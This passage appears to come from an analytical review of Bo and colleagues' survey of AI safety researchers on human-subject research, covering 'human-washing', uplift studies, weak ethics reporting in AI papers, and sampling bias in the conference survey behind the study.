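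The term builds on "participation-washing", from *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020). Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. If a developer of hospital software pays nurses to label 10,000 answers, their participation is work. If the developer invites them to one workshop, it is consulting them and can ignore what they say. Participation as justice would require a long-term partnership in which the nurses help decide what the software should do.

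Human-washing, as Bo and colleagues define it, is mainly a lack of rigour, whereas participation-washing mainly means that participants have little influence. A study can avoid human-washing and still add no new perspective.

Uplift studies are a good example. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want safety researchers to measure how much more harm a person could do with an advanced model than with conventional tools. If 30 of 100 volunteers with a chatbot complete a task relevant to biological weapons, compared with 20 of 100 with a search engine, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Such a study could be excellent, but the researchers choose the task and decide what counts as harm. They don't use the volunteers' opinions, and for this question they probably shouldn't.

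An uplift study is therefore weak evidence that the field has adopted social scientists' ways of thinking. Bo and colleagues argue that researchers running such studies largely keep machine learning's preference for controlled conditions and average effects, and rarely use what social scientists have learned about making experiments realistic. In Paskov and colleagues' sample, half of the 16 research teams included social scientists, which is a substantial presence, but the other half studied people without any.

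McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, reported that roughly 9% of papers at recent meetings of two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, collected original data from people. Fewer than a quarter of those papers confirmed independent ethical review, informed consent or payment of participants. Some researchers may have followed these practices without reporting them, but the figures suggest that AI researchers began studying people faster than they adopted other disciplines' norms for doing so.

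Bo and colleagues do not measure how common human-washing is, so the term is better read as a warning about what could happen than as a finding about the field. Some of their interviewees said that existing studies were too badly designed to answer their research questions, but poor design can come from inexperience as well as from a wish to look rigorous.

### Who was missing from the sample

IASEAI's conference exists to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so its attendees may be unusually open to other disciplines. According to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*, more than 800 researchers attended in 2026. Even if all 93 respondents attended, they would be less than 12% of the attendees, and the attendees are not a random sample of the field.

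A small difference in who attends a conference can have a large effect on the results of a survey conducted there. Suppose 300 of 1,000 technical researchers value human-subject research, and 15% of them attend, compared with 5% of the rest. Then 45 attendees value it and 35 do not. A perfect survey of those attendees would find 56% support, compared with 30% in the field.

This problem is worse in the interviews, because people who volunteer to discuss human-subject research are often already interested in it. Bo and colleagues have also all done such research. Their finding that experts broadly agree on its value is therefore less reliable than their findings about differences between groups.

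Bo and colleagues suggest that the true differences are probably larger than the ones they measured, because they reached too few sceptics. This is reasonable if the missing sceptics are mostly technical researchers. But they also recruited through their own networks, which may have brought in sociotechnical researchers who are especially enthusiastic about studying people and so inflated the measured differences.

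Only seven respondents worked in industry, although companies do much of the best-known technical safety research. A third of the sample had two years of experience or less. The survey may represent the views of academics and newcomers better than those of the people who decide what a large laboratory studies.

One survey also can't show whether acceptance is growing. An interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen promising movement towards funding sociotechnical work, but thought people in AI safety did not yet accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation. Asking the same questions at later conferences would help, provided Bo and colleagues also tracked who attended. If IASEAI attracted more psychologists each year, average support for human-subject research would rise without any technical researcher changing their mind.
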